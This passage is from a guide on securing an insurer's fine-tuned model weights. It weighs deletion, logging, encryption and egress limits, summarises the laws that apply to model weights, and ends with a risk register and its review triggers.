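| Encryption with separately held keys | About a week, plus upkeep | Protects backups, lost disks and files in a bucket that someone opens by mistake | Anyone allowed to use the key, or an intruder on a machine that has loaded the model |
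| Access logs | A day, plus storage | Show who read a file and when | The theft itself |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Several weeks, plus complaints | Slow down or block large transfers | Small files, and transfers to approved destinations |

Deletion comes first because it takes little effort and works against every kind of thief, including insiders. It also makes the other controls easier, since there are fewer files to encrypt and watch. The insurer should still wait for its lawyers before deleting the pilot's checkpoints, which may be evidence.

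Logging is the next priority, even though it doesn't prevent theft. Without logs, the insurer can't tell whether its other controls work, and after an incident it could conclude only that the model may have been copied.

Encryption doesn't stop a thief whose login can read the files, whether they are in the insurer's own storage or at the host. The protection improves if the key has its own access list, managed by a different team. A stranger who finds the bucket open then can't read checkpoint 17, because he isn't on the key's access list. The insurer must also back up the key, because losing it could make the checkpoint permanently unreadable.

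Short-lived credentials have a similar gap. At 1 gigabit per second, someone with a one-hour credential can download 450 GB, or 28 copies of B's release weights. The short expiry helps mainly when someone finds a key weeks later in a script or at a supplier.

Limiting where outgoing traffic can go will probably protect the insurer more than limiting its volume. B's training machines need to reach only the insurer's own storage and a few software sites, and a firewall can block everything else, whatever the file size. A thief could still send an adapter out through one of the approved sites. To make this harder, the insurer can merge the adapter into the base model and delete the small adapter file. The thief would then have to move 16 GB, or 4 GB after compression.

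### What the law requires

The laws that mention model weights apply to the developers of very large models. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The accompanying voluntary code of practice includes keeping a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which is the same kind of inventory the insurer has just made.

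California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from January 2027 and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

B is far below these thresholds. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. If B's base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold and less than a hundredth of California's, and the insurer's fine-tuning adds almost nothing to the total.

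AI companies' own frameworks bind only the companies that publish them, and those companies can change them. They carry some legal weight in California, where SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its published framework. The insurer can use the frameworks to question D's supplier. They mainly concern the supplier's own frontier models, so the insurer should ask whether the same protection covers customers' tuned versions.

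Other laws do bind the insurer. European and British data protection law requires appropriate security for personal data, which matters if a model can reproduce claimants' details. If the insurer is in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act also requires it to keep an inventory of its information assets and a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, which should already include B's checkpoints and host.

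Under trade-secret law, by contrast, protection depends partly on the owner's own precautions. In both the EU and the United States, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. An insurer that had restricted C to named readers, kept logs and made its consultant sign a confidentiality agreement would have a decent argument if someone stole a copy. Its argument would be much weaker if it had left the file in a public bucket for fourteen months, even against someone who plainly knew he shouldn't take it.

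### The finished risk register

The register uses wide bands because the likelihoods could be wrong by a factor of ten. A low likelihood is under 1 per cent a year, medium is 1 to 10 per cent, and high is over 10 per cent. A low impact is under $50,000, medium is $50,000 to $500,000, and high is over $500,000. "Unknown" is a valid entry, and usually a reason to act sooner. The pilot's row assumes that its bucket was open and had no logs.

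| Risk | Likelihood | Financial impact | Personal data at risk? | Owner and action | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: copied from the open bucket | Unknown; may have happened | Low | Yes, staff emails | IT security tests for memorised emails, then deletes the files when the lawyers agree | Any copy already taken |
| B: stolen from the insurer's storage | Medium | Medium | Yes, claims | Claims analytics deletes old checkpoints, the laptop copy and the stray adapter | Checkpoint 17, the registry copy, and backups until they expire |
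| B: stolen at the host | Medium | Medium | Yes, claims | Contract manager has the development copy deleted and negotiates terms | The production copy |
| B: passed on by the consultant | Unknown; no reply yet | Medium | Yes, claims | Contract manager chases the reply; future testers get a login | A copy that the insurer can't check |
| B: imitated through the interface | Low | Low | Only what the answers contain | Platform team sets daily limits | Slow copying by staff |
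| C: stolen from the insurer's servers | Low | High | Possibly | Fraud team deletes older versions and requires two approvals for a copy | An employee with access who takes a bribe |
| C: imitated by an employee | Low | High | Unlikely | Fraud team restricts the test form and hides scores | Patient testing with real claims |
| D: stolen at the supplier or imitated | Low | Medium | Yes, the training examples | Contract manager gets written answers; platform team limits the access key | The supplier's own security |
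| A | Not applicable: no weights changed | – | – | – | – |

A senior manager should sign the last column, since it lists the risks the insurer has decided to accept. The contract manager has three rows that depend on replies from other companies, so the register also needs a deadline for each, after which someone more senior decides.

The insurer should review the register once a year, and reopen the relevant row sooner if any of these things happens:

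- A team trains or fine-tunes a model, including in a trial that it expects to throw away.
- A host changes its subcontractors, reports a breach or starts to offer downloads of tuned models.
- Someone who could read the weights leaves or changes jobs.
- A deletion date passes without confirmation.
- The insurer starts to give customers instant decisions from C.
- Someone releases a free model that summarises claims as well as B, which lowers B's value to a rival but not the need to protect claimants' details.
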